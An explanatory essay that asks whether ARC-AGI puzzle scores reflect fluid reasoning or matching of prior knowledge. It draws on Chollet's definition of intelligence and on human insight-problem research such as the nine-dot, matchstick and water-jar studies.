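# Whether novel-puzzle tests of AI measure fluid reasoning or the matching of prior knowledge

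## What the puzzles ask and the two explanations of success

Novel-puzzle tests of artificial intelligence are collections of small problems, each with its own hidden rule. Their designers try to make the problems unlike anything an AI system met in training. The best-known collection is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), which François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. According to *ARC-AGI-1*, a web page by ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, Chollet wanted to find out how AI handles problems it had not been trained for. A high score therefore looks like evidence that a machine can reason about something new, but it might also mean that the machine recognised the puzzles, or puzzles of that kind, from its training material. Psychologists who study how people get stuck on puzzles, and how they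 get unstuck, have examined a similar distinction for most of a century.

### A puzzle from start to finish

An ARC puzzle, usually called a "task", consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one unpaired grid. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid, the input, into the second, the output. The solver has to work out the rule from the pairs and then draw the missing output for the unpaired grid.

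The data files represent colours as digits. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) gives the usual key, in which 0 is black, 4 is yellow, 5 is grey and 7 is orange. Black is mostly empty background. The example pair below, shown with dots in place of zeros, comes from *arc agi mini docs geom only*, a collection of altered ARC tasks on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The puzzle is a variant of one in the original 2019 set.

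```
input        output

4 . .        4 . . . . . . . .
. . 4        . . 4 . . . . . .
4 . .        4 . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . 4 . .
             . . . . . . . . 4
             . . . . . . 4 . .
             4 . . . . . . . .
             . . 4 . . . . . .
             4 . . . . . . . .
```

The output is three times as wide and three times as tall as the input, so it divides into nine blocks of 3×3, one for each cell of the input. Six of the blocks are empty, and the other three each contain a copy of the input. The copies are at the top left, middle right and bottom left, the same positions as the yellow cells in the input. So the rule is to replace each coloured cell with a copy of the input, and each black cell with an empty block.

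In the test grid, the top two rows are all orange, and the bottom row is orange only in the middle. The answer therefore has seven copies of the grid, one for each orange cell, and two empty blocks for the black corners at the bottom. All 81 cells of the answer have to be right.

In the format described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, a puzzle usually has three example pairs (a file may hold two to ten) and one test grid. The solver gets two attempts and earns credit only for an output that matches the official solution in shape, colour and position. Grids can be up to 30×30 cells, in ten colours. People find most of the original puzzles easy. They solve them in about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

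The examples narrow the choice of rule but never prove one, as a toy task in the same guide shows. A 2×2 grid with one coloured cell turns into a grid full of that colour, so a 1 among zeros gives four 1s, a 4 gives four 4s, and a 6 gives four 6s. The test grid contains an 8, so the answer is four 8s. "Fill the grid with the one colour present" fits all of this. So does "fill the grid with the largest number", because zero is the smallest digit. The two rules give different results only on a grid that no example shows, such as one with two 3s and a 7, where "the one colour present" picks out nothing and "the largest number" gives four 7s. The guide adds that the pairing of digits with colours is arbitrary, so the designer can hardly have intended a rule about the size of digits. A program that reads digits might still come up with the second rule, which would never occur to a person who sees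 coloured squares.

The intended rule is the one the designer had in mind, and an unintended rule is one that fits the examples without capturing that idea. Even ARC researchers have trouble telling the two apart. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a real task on 3×3 grids in which each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. Other researchers had written two programs to generate new examples of the task. One keeps to the 3×3 layout. The other makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and colours the row according to which region contains the grey cell. Both programs are consistent with the original examples, but Beger and colleagues note that a solver would have little reason to infer the wider version from the original task alone.

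ARC-AGI has had three generations. The first, from November 2019, has the format just described. The second, from March 2025, keeps that format but uses rules that have more steps or change with context. The third replaces grid pairs with turn-based games on a 64×64 grid in 16 colours, in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal by acting. ARC Prize released a preview of six games in July 2025 and the full set in March 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) uses the preview date for this generation in its comparison.

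### Fluid and crystallized

Chollet meant ARC to measure fluid intelligence, a term from the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who distinguished it from crystallized intelligence in papers of 1943 and 1963. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) explain fluid intelligence as the reasoning ability people use on novel problems, and crystallized intelligence as the knowledge and know-how they have built up through instruction. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 with the method taught in school is reusing crystallized knowledge. A person seeing the yellow grid for the first time has no learned method for it, so a solution would have to come from fluid reasoning, which means working out relations or rules that the solver did not already know to apply.

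Psychologists have long tested fluid intelligence in people with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the figure that completes a pattern of shapes. *ARCANA* (2026) calls these matrices a canonical example of such tests. ARC looks similar, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou warn against reading much into the resemblance. ARC solvers must construct an answer rather than choose one from a list, and they have many more possibilities to search through. To Arkoudas and Batzoglou's knowledge, nobody has shown that people who do well on ARC also do well on established measures of fluid intelligence, a gap Chollet acknowledged in 2019. They would not be surprised by some correlation. Still, ARC's designer intended it to measure fluid intelligence, and nobody has yet established that it does.

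Even a perfect measure of fluid reasoning would not fully capture real-world intellectual performance. The benchmark paper *GIM* (2026) supports this point with the psychologist John Carroll's statistical work on ability tests, which indicates that such performance depends on fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge working together. ARC deliberately isolates fluid reasoning from acquired knowledge, so it leaves out how the two work together.

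Nobody can isolate fluid reasoning completely. To solve the yellow grid, a solver needs the ideas of a shape, a copy and a position, which the examples do not teach. These ideas are priors, meaning knowledge the solver has before seeing the task. Chollet therefore allowed only priors that all humans can be expected to share. ARC takes these from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on core knowledge, which holds that people have a small set of basic notions from infancy, chiefly about objects, numbers, actions and space. The ARC Prize Foundation lets the designers of its games rely on the idea that things persist and collide, on symmetry, on inside and outside, on gravity, and on the idea that some things pursue goals. They may not use letters, numerals, a picture of a key, or the convention that green means "go". If all solvers start with the same priors, differences in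 their scores should come from how they use them.

That reasoning works fairly well for people. But most of the AI systems that now take these tests are language models, programs trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Many are reasoning models, which are further trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that such models lack most of the infant's notions of objects, actions and space, but have learned a huge stock of computer code, including the standard ways of manipulating grids. Priors that the designers excluded therefore return "through the back door", as Arkoudas and Batzoglou put it, when a model solves an ARC task by writing a Python program that draws on this stock.

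The yellow grid illustrates this. Its solution uses the Kronecker product, an operation that replaces every cell of one grid with a scaled copy of another. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, provides it as a single function. A programmer who has used the function may see the answer immediately, because they have a schema for it that no infant has. A schema is a stored pattern that links a type of problem to a way of solving it.

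### Why Chollet's definition turns on priors

In the 2019 paper, Chollet also proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains at tasks it was not prepared for, relative to its prior knowledge and experience.

The calculation averages a score over a range of tasks. The score for each task is the skill the system ends up with, multiplied by the difficulty of the generalization and divided by the sum of the system's priors and experience. The difficulty is larger the further the task lies from what the system already knew and had practised. This description leaves out some weights in the full formula. Chollet expressed the quantities in terms of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody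 can compute the number for a real system. The definition is more useful as a guide to what one would have to know about a system.

Suppose two systems each solve 80 puzzles out of 100. One started with core knowledge and saw three example pairs per puzzle, while the other had first practised on a million puzzles in the same style. By Chollet's definition, the second system is much less intelligent. It needed far more experience, which increases the divisor, and its practice made the test more similar to what it already knew, which reduces the difficulty being divided. If a system had stored all the answers, the difficulty would be zero, and even a score of 100% would add nothing to its measured intelligence.

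So a score can't measure intelligence in this sense without an estimate of the solver's priors and experience. One can make a fair guess for people, but the estimate is very hard for a language model because its training material is enormous and developers seldom publish it. People can disagree about whether that training counts as priors or experience, but it makes little difference because the two are added together. Chollet anticipated the difficulty and recommended comparing the intelligence only of systems with sufficiently similar priors. Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote this recommendation and observe that people use ARC all the time to compare humans with language models, whose priors are radically different.

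Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper with almost the same title, has one speaker doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, though the speaker finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That position is reasonable, and it doesn't affect the point about priors. Someone who rejects the definition still needs to know whether a puzzle was new to the solver before taking the answer as a sign of fluid reasoning.

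### From two explanations to four grades

Suppose a model returns the correct 81 cells for the orange grid. One explanation is fluid reasoning, in which the model compares the example pairs, works out the rule about copies and applies it. The other is prior matching, in which the model connects the puzzle to an answer or schema it has already stored. Both produce the same grid, and standard scoring checks only the grid, as Beger and colleagues complain.

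These two explanations, which people usually use to frame the dispute, are too coarse. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, says that plain language models can only memorise and retrieve patterns from their training data, or fill in between them. It says that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence", but only in domains that their training covers well. The Foundation itself calls this situation strange. If fluid reasoning is what a solver does without a ready method, it should not be limited to domains the solver already knows.

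The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, is an older example of the same problem. It had a library of grid operations that its author had written by hand, and it tried combinations of them by brute force until one reproduced the examples. Every operation was prior knowledge, but nobody had stored the combinations, so neither "reasoning" nor "matching" fits what the program did. (The Foundation describes this program a page after stating that no previously learned heuristics help in solving ARC-AGI-1, and the two passages are hard to reconcile.) A scale of four grades, from pure recall to a new way of seeing the puzzle, describes such cases better than those two categories.

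The most basic way to match prior knowledge is to recall the item itself. ARC Prize publishes the toy task with the 2×2 grids on a public web page, along with its answer. A model that has memorized that page can produce the four 8s without using the example pairs. More than a thousand full-sized tasks are also online with their solutions, and at least some developers have trained their models on public ARC tasks.

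The next grade is matching a known schema. If the toy task had a 3 in a different corner instead of the 8, no stored answer would fit, but a solver that knows the schema "spread the only colour over the whole grid" would only need to notice that it applies and fill in the new colour. The programmer who thinks of the Kronecker product on seeing the yellow grid is also matching a known schema, though a more impressive one.

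The level above schema matching is combining known rules in a new way. Suppose a solver knows how to mirror a shape and how to recolour one, and the examples show shapes that are flipped left to right and then given a colour that depends on how many cells they contain. The solver knows both steps but has to work out the unfamiliar sequence. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) is designed to test this ability. It gives a model three example pairs of 10×10 grids, and the model must infer several transformations from them and apply these to a final grid. Vahdati and colleagues sort the tasks of the first two ARC generations into six types and consider those that require several rules in sequence the hardest.

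The top grade is forming a new representation, which requires the solver to reinterpret the parts of the puzzle. *ARCANA* reproduces an example from Copycat, a program for solving letter puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *xyz* change to? The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but no letter follows *z*. *Z* ends the alphabet as *a* begins it, so *xyz* is a kind of mirror image of *abc*. The solver can therefore read it from right to left and replace "next" with "previous", which changes *x* to *w* and gives *wyz*. Something similar can happen with grids. Vahdati and colleagues show an ARC task in which short red lines look at first like objects in their own right, but the solution treats them as axes and draws blue-green diamonds symmetrically around them.

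The main disagreement is over whether combining known rules counts as fluid reasoning. Almost everyone would count forming a new representation and exclude recall. Schema matching falls on the crystallized side of Cattell's distinction because the solver reuses a method it already had. People who take high scores as a sign of reasoning can accept this without giving up their view.

Those who count combining known operations as fluid reasoning can point out that no one told the solver which operations to use or in what order, so it did not already know to apply the combined rule. They can add that people probably solve many ARC tasks this way. Vahdati and colleagues seem to agree, because they treat poor performance on combined rules as a limitation of the systems' reasoning, which makes sense only if good performance would be evidence of reasoning.

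The sceptical reply has two parts. First, a program that tries every combination until one fits has not worked out much about the grid, and Vahdati and colleagues ask whether success through massive search is intelligence or a brute-force imitation of it. Second, a model trained on enough combinations may have had one similar to the "new" one in its training. The ARC Prize Foundation takes roughly the second view of reasoning models. It judges that they still depend on task-specific training, but that they now learn chains of reasoning steps from it, whereas earlier models learned the data itself.

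Chollet's definition suggests treating this as a matter of degree, which seems right. Combining known rules is fluid reasoning when the solver uses the examples to find the combination. It becomes less so as the examples guide the search less, or as the solver has practised on more puzzles like the one being solved. A sceptic who counts only forming a new representation as fluid reasoning sets a standard that most people do not meet in the 30 seconds they spend on an ordinary ARC task.

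A grade depends on both the solver and the puzzle, so no designer can set it through the puzzle alone. This affects every experiment on the subject. A person who has once seen the trick with the reversed alphabet has a schema for the next puzzle of that sort. Copycat's letter puzzles have been in print for decades, and their inventors discuss *wyz* as one of the answers, so a language model trained on those discussions can answer that puzzle by recall.

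## Impasse and restructuring in human problem solving

For about a century, psychologists have used insight problems to get people to form new representations in the laboratory. The obvious first reading of these puzzles blocks the solution, so most solvers must see the puzzle differently to solve it. The puzzles require very little knowledge, and people who fail at them usually have every skill the solution calls for. They fail because other knowledge, which is sound in ordinary life, leads them to view the puzzle the wrong way. Insight problems therefore distinguish having knowledge from recognizing that one must set it aside.

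### Three puzzles that mislead

In *The irreconcilability of insight*, Shupe (2024) considers the nine-dot problem perhaps the most frequently used test of insight in people. Nine dots are arranged in a square, and the solver must connect them all with four straight lines without lifting the pencil.

```
1   2   3

4   5   6

7   8   9
```

Most people who try the nine-dot problem keep their lines inside the square. Three lines, through 1, 2 and 3, then down through 6 and 9, then back through 8 to 7, cover seven dots but leave 4 and 5, and no straight line from 7 passes through both. The other routes inside the square also fall short. The solution starts at 1, runs through 2 and 3, and continues for one more dot's distance. The second line comes back diagonally through 6 and 8 to a point below 7. The third goes up through 7 and 4 to 1, and the fourth runs from 1 through 5 to 9. The instructions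 don't say to stay inside the square, but people add that rule themselves because the dots look like a box.

In matchstick arithmetic, matches form a false equation in Roman numerals, and the solver has to make it true by moving one match. In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) gave students the item III = III + III. The left side equals three and the right side six, so it is natural to move a match from one number to another, but this brings the two sides no closer than four and five. The solution is to lay the plus sign's upright match flat, making a second equals sign: III = III = III.

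In his 1942 water-jar experiment, Abraham Luchins used practice problems to create the misleading knowledge himself. He asked people to measure out 100 units of water with jars that held 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice. The same method solved the next several problems. A later problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is much easier to fill the 23 jar and pour off 3. People who had done the practice problems tended to use the long method, while those who hadn't tended to see the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, and many of the practised people got stuck, although the problem needs only one subtraction (28 − 3).

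Psychologists call this tendency mental set, or the Einstellung effect. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), in *Intuition and Insight*, describe it as trying to solve a problem with methods that worked on similar problems but are inefficient for this one or don't apply to it. Luchins produced the effect within a few minutes, whereas the habits that hinder solvers in matchstick arithmetic come from years of schooling.

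### Two accounts of getting stuck

A person who eventually solves the nine-dot problem was able to solve it all along. Why did they get stuck, and how did they overcome the impasse?

Stellan Ohlsson set out representational change theory in 1992, and Knoblich and colleagues made it specific enough to test. On this theory, a solver who reads a puzzle automatically recalls whatever past experience it resembles. That experience determines what the solver treats as changeable, and therefore which moves seem worth trying. If none of those moves leads to the solution, the solver runs out of ideas and reaches an impasse. Persistent failure then leads to restructuring, a change in how the solver represents the problem. The solver can now think of moves that had not come to mind before, and if the solution is short, completes it quickly.

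Knoblich and colleagues proposed that restructuring happens in two ways, neither of them deliberate. In constraint relaxation, the solver drops an assumption about which moves are allowed. In chunk decomposition, the solver breaks a familiar pattern into its parts.

They also proposed that people give up narrow assumptions more readily than wide ones. In matchstick arithmetic, the narrowest assumption is that a number keeps its value. A wider one is that plus, minus and equals signs stay as they are, and the widest is that an equation has to calculate something, which rules out III = III = III. They proposed a similar order for chunks, with loose chunks, whose parts mean something on their own, easier to break up than tight ones. VI is loose because V and I are both numerals, while X is tight because a slanted stick means nothing in arithmetic.

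The opposing view is that insight is ordinary search. Öllinger, Fedor and colleagues call this the "nothing special" approach in *Insight into the ten-penny problem* (2016) and trace it to Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon. In 1990 Kaplan and Simon argued that insight problems differ from other problems only in having a huge or badly defined space of possible moves, so the solver needs good rules of thumb to search it. They fit this view only loosely, because they also described insight as a switch from searching one space to searching another. Robert Weisberg has made a related argument that creative solutions develop gradually from past experience.

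MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle turned the search view into a computer model of the nine-dot problem in 2001. Their simulated solver draws each line to cover as many dots as possible, then compares the number of dots left with the number of lines left. Öllinger and colleagues give the example of a solver who plans two lines ahead and covers three dots with the first line and two with the second. The two remaining lines cannot cover the other four dots while staying inside the square, and at this point the solver may start looking for other kinds of moves. A solver who plans only one line ahead has to draw another line before finding this out.

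These accounts make different predictions about impasse. If Ohlsson is right, people should get stuck when their first reading of the problem excludes the solution, stay stuck longer when the assumption blocking them is broader, and move quickly once they give it up. In the progress-monitoring model of MacGregor and colleagues, people should abandon the square once they notice that they are falling behind, so those who can plan further ahead should abandon it sooner. Weisberg's gradual view gives no particular reason to expect an impasse. Öllinger and colleagues object that progress monitoring explains how people discover that the square is too small, but not how they think of using the space outside it. They favour a combination in which people search, restructure, and then search again, because the space outside the square is infinite and a solver who enters it still needs some way to choose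 lines. That seems the most sensible reading of the nine-dot problem, and it means that Ohlsson's account and progress monitoring conflict less than they appear to.

### Which problems are hard, and for how long

Knoblich and colleagues tested their order of difficulty on 20 students at the University of Hamburg. Each student worked through two blocks of six problems, with five minutes per problem. The second block had new equations of the same types. The table gives the median solution times and an example of each type from the first block.

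| Type | False equation | Solution | What the solver has to give up | Median, first block | Median, second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers keep their values | 40 s | 33 s |
| B | I = II + II | I = III − II | Numbers and signs both stay fixed | 155 s | 38 s |
| C | III = III + III | III = III = III | Signs stay fixed, and an equation calculates something | 300 s | 10 s |
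| D | XI = III + III | VI = III + III | Numbers keep their values, and X is a single thing | 140 s | 42 s |

The researchers entered 300 seconds, the time limit, for every problem a student failed to solve, so at least half the students never solved type C in the first block. All four types take one move, and none needs arithmetic beyond primary school. Knoblich and colleagues point out that ordinary search, in which people try some moves before others, can explain the results only with an extra assumption about which moves come late. Their theory predicted that order in advance.

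The times for type C in the second block matter most for interpreting a puzzle score. Students solved these problems in a median of 10 seconds, although at least half of them had failed a similar problem in the first block. On the scale of four grades, a task that had required forming a new representation now required only matching a known schema, after one encounter, and the written answers alone would not reveal the change. The result is weaker as evidence about insight because the experimenters told students the solution to any problem they failed, so many of the fast solvers in the second block had learned the trick from someone else.

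In another experiment, Knoblich and colleagues tested the effect of assumptions separately from that of chunks. They gave 16 students equations that already had two equals signs, and all of them solved type C. Of 18 students given ordinary equations, 61% solved it. The solution rate for type D hardly differed (69% in the first group, 61% in the second), as one would expect if its difficulty comes from the X. This is stronger evidence than the order of difficulty alone, because the researchers removed one obstacle and left the other in place.

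In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) had 189 people attempt five matchstick problems online while thinking aloud, with four minutes for each. They avoided the problem of given-away solutions by never showing the answer to an unsolved puzzle. Participants solved 80.7% of the problems that only required moving a match between loose numerals, but 19.2% of those that required a second equals sign.

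Some participants got five matchstick problems of the same type, and others got five of different types. Estimated accuracy in the same-type group rose from 32% on the first problem to 75% on the last, while in the mixed group it stayed between 32% and 39%. After their first success, people in the same-type group solved 83.7% of the remaining problems, compared with 44.0% in the mixed group, and they took about half as long. This suggests that people improved mainly because they discovered something they could reuse on one type of problem, and much less because they had practiced with matches in general.

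The recordings show some of this. On the problem they first solved, people in both groups considered about two fewer distinct moves than on their earlier failures. Nasvytis and Fan take this as consistent with a narrower search, but it may partly reflect time, since a failed attempt always lasted the full four minutes and a successful one could end sooner. People's remarks after their first success are stronger evidence. In the same-type group only, remarks that named the type of problem or compared it with an earlier one rose from 0.3% to 2.1% of everything said. Such remarks were still rare, but a person with a new schema might be expected to make them.

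Representational change theory explains performance on matchstick problems well. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich extended the test to matchstick problems that take two moves, varying how useful rules of thumb were and how much the solver had to restructure. The amount of restructuring strongly affected how many people succeeded, while the usefulness of rules of thumb had minimal effects. The nine-dot problem probably depends more on search, because there are so many possible lines to draw.

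### Impasse and suddenness

In *Problem solving stages in the five square problem*, Fedor, Szathmáry and Öllinger (2015) checked whether impasse is a reliable sign of restructuring. If it were, an observer could look for it in any solver. They used a puzzle in which five squares of matchsticks form a cross and the solver must move three sticks to leave four equal squares. They recorded every movement on screen, and counted a run of moves to new positions as search and a run of repeated positions, or an unusually long pause, as impasse.

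Thirty-nine people in the final analysis solved the puzzle. Eight of them searched without ever reaching an impasse. Eleven searched, got stuck and then solved it, as in the textbook description, and the other 20 went back and forth between search and impasse, often several times. Fedor and colleagues count the first two groups, 19 people, as fitting the standard stage model, but the eight who never got stuck fit only because the model allows people to solve a puzzle without an impasse.

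Some participants also had a button to press whenever they felt stuck. Of those who failed, 79% pressed it at least once, compared with 33% of those who succeeded, but people pressed it no more often during behavioural impasses than while they were searching. Fedor and colleagues consider two possible explanations, that participants were too busy to monitor their feelings or that repetition and pauses are poor measures of being stuck. Either way, people may restructure a problem without reaching an impasse, and researchers cannot tell when an impasse occurs from reports of feeling stuck.

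In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe studied the feeling of suddenness by asking people to rate how "warm", or close to the solution, they felt while working on a problem. Warmth rose gradually for algebra and step-by-step puzzles, and more suddenly for insight problems. This does not establish that insight is a special process, because Metcalfe and Wiebe had sorted the problems into kinds beforehand and, as Zander and colleagues note, there are no agreed criteria for what counts as an insight problem. The usual criteria refer back to the "aha" experience, which makes the definition circular.

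Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, used one kind of problem throughout and asked solvers which solutions came with an aha. Thirty-six people saw sets of three words and had to find a fourth that forms a compound with each, such as *horse* for *power*, *shoe* and *radish*. Every five or six seconds, they rated their warmth, or how close they felt to a solution, from 0 to 4. Over the last three ratings before a solution, warmth rose by 2.59 points when people reported an aha and by 1.43 when they did not.

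That is a clear difference, but the experimenters had told participants that an aha involves understanding the solution suddenly, so the result partly reflects that definition. A study of magic tricks, which Kizilirmak and colleagues discuss, found no such difference. Participants also reported an aha for 57% of the puzzles they had failed to solve, when the experimenters showed them the answer. An aha is evidence that something has started to make sense to a person, but it can't establish that the person restructured the problem to get there. Kizilirmak and colleagues suggest that associations with the answer build up outside awareness until they are strong enough to notice, in which case a gradual process may underlie the sudden feeling.

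### Is insight a separate ability?

If insight were a special faculty, success at insight problems should depend little on general reasoning ability. In *Working Memory Facilitates Insight Instead of Hindering It*, Chuderski and Jastrzębski (2017) framed the question in terms of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and work on it. On the nothing-special view, people with more working memory should do better at insight problems. On the special-process view, working memory should make no difference or even do harm, perhaps because people who concentrate well also persist longer with a wrong approach.

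Their larger study favours the nothing-special view. In *Much Ado About Aha!*, Chuderski and Jastrzębski (2018) gave 318 adults 40 insight problems, including matchstick and word-association items, along with 13 working-memory tasks and four tests of fluid reasoning. Working memory accounted for 51.8% of the variance between people in insight problem solving. Insight problem solving and fluid reasoning shared 84.6% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.92. The link with working memory was just as strong for problems solved with a reported insight as for those solved without one. Chuderski and Jastrzębski concluded that little about insight is unique after accounting for working memory.

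Other researchers dispute how general this is. In *The Relationship Between Working Memory and Insight Depends on Moderators*, DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth (2017) replied to the earlier paper that substantial evidence shows people reaching insights more easily when they exert less deliberate control. They think the relationship between working memory and insight depends on the person and the situation. *How Working Memory Provides Representational Change During Insight Problem Solving* reviews findings on both sides, including one that insight problems depend on working memory as much as other problems do, but that only insight problems are related to "breaking the frame". *Insightful Imagery is Related to Working Memory Updating* reports an overlap of up to 30% between insight and one component of working memory, the ability to keep replacing old information with new.

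The 2018 study is large and used many kinds of problem, so its finding that insight does not appear to be a separate ability in people deserves considerable weight. But a correlation concerns who succeeds, and the same people can be good at two quite different steps in solving a puzzle. Someone with a good working memory, for example, will run out of options inside the nine-dot square sooner and so be ready to look outside it sooner. Restructuring can therefore be a distinct step without requiring a separate ability, which supports treating a new representation as the top grade of fluid reasoning instead of placing it on a scale of its own.

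Chuderski and Jastrzębski connected insight problems with fluid reasoning by giving the same people both kinds of test. That evidence does not carry over to machines, so nobody can assume that a language model that does well on one kind will also do well on the other.

### Japanese riddles for language models

Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, tested AI models on insight problems. They used nazonazo, short riddles that Japanese people know from childhood and that rely on puns, numbers read as sounds, the parts of written characters, or hidden instructions. One famous riddle asks which *pan* nobody can eat. *Pan* is Japanese for bread, so the solver first thinks of stale or burnt loaves. To reach the answer, *furaipan* (frying pan), the solver has to stop treating *pan* as a food and treat it as a sound that can end a longer word.

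Mizumoto and colleagues collected 201 riddles from a public website. In an online survey, 126 people each tried 20 riddles from a subset of 120 and averaged 52.9%. Their scores clustered at 0 and 20 out of 20. The researchers see this as consistent with earlier work on insight, but even if people solve each riddle either completely or not at all, that would not by itself push their totals over 20 riddles to the extremes. Differences in effort or in familiarity with the riddles seem at least as likely an explanation, and they make the human average only a rough basis for comparison.

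The 38 models tested were released between 2023 and 2025. Each had one attempt per riddle, with no web search or worked examples. On the 120 riddles, models without special training in reasoning averaged 7.6%, and reasoning models averaged 17.6%. GPT-5, the newest and best of them, scored within the margin of error around the human average. All of these models are now well behind the frontier, so their scores don't show what current systems can do, but the way they failed is of more lasting interest.

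Mizumoto and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models for cases in which the correct answer appeared as a candidate but the model then gave a wrong one. These cases, which they call verification failure, made up 9 of the 172 wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash (5%), 35 of 140 from Claude Opus 4 (25%), 48 of 157 from DeepSeek-R1 (31%) and 48 of 122 from Grok 4 (39%). In each case the model apparently reached the right idea but failed to identify it as correct.

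The count comes from searching the text before the final line for the exact correct answer. Mizumoto and colleagues regard it as a lower bound, because it misses correct ideas expressed in different words. But it can also include responses that show no insight, since a short word may appear by accident or in a long list of guesses that the model never seriously considered.

Mizumoto and colleagues also argue that verification failure is hard to reconcile with memorization, because a model that had stored the answer should have accepted it immediately. This is a fair argument against recall of the exact riddle, but a weaker one against schema matching. A model could have learned that such riddles depend on sound, used that pattern to generate candidates, and still been unable to identify the right one. The argument also doesn't apply to the riddles the models got right. The answers to those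 riddles were one click away from the questions on a public website, so some of the successes could be recall.

Verification failure also differs from impasse. Someone stuck on the matchstick problem III = III + III has not thought of changing the plus sign. Once they do, they can check the result at a glance. A riddle's answer can't be checked this way, since the only test of *furaipan* is whether it seems a good enough joke. ARC puzzles are more like matchstick problems, because a solver can check whether a candidate rule reproduces the example pairs.

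A reader could look for impasse in a model's written reasoning with Fedor and colleagues' measure, by finding stretches in which the model returns to the same few candidates. Pauses would not help, because a stuck model keeps producing text. Restructuring might appear as a change in what the candidates have in common, such as from kinds of bread to words that end in *pan*, followed by a quick solution. Nasvytis and Fan's results suggest also looking for remarks that identify the type of puzzle, though in people these remarks came after the discovery and reflected its reuse.

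A model's written account of getting stuck and then seeing the solution would be weak evidence that it had done so. Mizumoto and colleagues accept that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces an answer, and they treat it only as a rough diagnostic. A model's training data also includes many such accounts by people, so it can produce the phrases without going through the process. Shupe raises a related difficulty about animals. Researchers identify insight in people largely by asking whether they had an aha experience, and in animals by quite different signs, so they may not be studying the same capacity in both. Researchers can ask a language model too, but its reply is weaker evidence than a person's, and even people pressed the "stuck" button at the wrong times.

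In the matchstick experiments, Knoblich and colleagues worked out in advance which assumption each puzzle would trigger and predicted which puzzles would be hard. They then removed one obstacle and checked whether only the difficulty it caused disappeared. This method gives better evidence because it doesn't rely on anyone describing an insight, and an experimenter can also use it on a model whose reasoning is hidden.

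## What hints reveal about why a puzzle is hard

The simplest way to remove an obstacle from a puzzle is to give the solver a hint. If people fail without the hint and succeed with it, they probably failed partly because they lacked what it supplied. How much more an experimenter can conclude depends on what the hint contains.

An assumption hint corrects a false assumption, as when an experimenter says that the lines in the nine-dot problem may leave the square. An analogue hint points to a problem the solver already knows whose solution has the same structure. A rule hint states the principle of the solution, so the solver only has to apply it. For the ARC puzzle with the yellow cells, an assumption hint might be that the output is nine separate blocks and not one picture. An analogue hint might be a mosaic in which some tiles show the whole mosaic in miniature. The rule hint would be that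 copies of the input replace its coloured cells.

If an assumption hint raises the solution rate, the solvers probably had the skills they needed, but their first reading of the puzzle kept them from using those skills. A rise after an analogue hint suggests that they had useful knowledge but had not thought of it. A rise after a rule hint suggests that they could apply the rule but had not found it. The human experiments show how each of these inferences can be wrong.

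### Removing a false assumption

In Norman Maier's two-string problem (1931), the solver has to tie together the ends of two strings that hang from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. The solution is to tie something heavy to one string, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. Maier found that seeing a string sway helped people solve the problem. *Where Does Eureka Come From?* (Ammalainen and Moroshkina, 2022) explains this as a change of representation, in which the solver comes to see the string as a pendulum. It also describes a later experiment that raised the solution rate by having people move their arms in a way related to the solution.

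A swaying string is not a pure assumption hint, because it also shows people part of the answer. Karl Duncker's candle problem allows a hint that doesn't. The solver gets a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and has to fix the candle to a wall so that it burns properly. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf. People find this more easily when the tacks lie beside the box instead of in it. Emptying the box only makes it look less like a container, without showing people that it could be a shelf.

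In their 1990 work, Kaplan and Simon used the mutilated checkerboard, a puzzle about whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from an 8×8 board. People tend to try one arrangement after another. None can work, because each domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Kaplan and Simon varied how noticeable this pairing of colours was, for example by putting the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares. Öllinger and colleagues report that making the crucial features more noticeable raised the solution rate. Kaplan and Simon took this as support for the search view, since people can see from the labels where to look.

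In these three puzzles, one change makes a large difference. In the nine-dot problem, by contrast, Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba found in 1981 that telling people they may draw lines outside the square worked only together with other hints that gave away part of the solution, such as the first line. Many participants did draw lines outside the square and still could not connect the dots. If people failed only because they thought they had to stay inside the square, the instruction alone should have been nearly enough.

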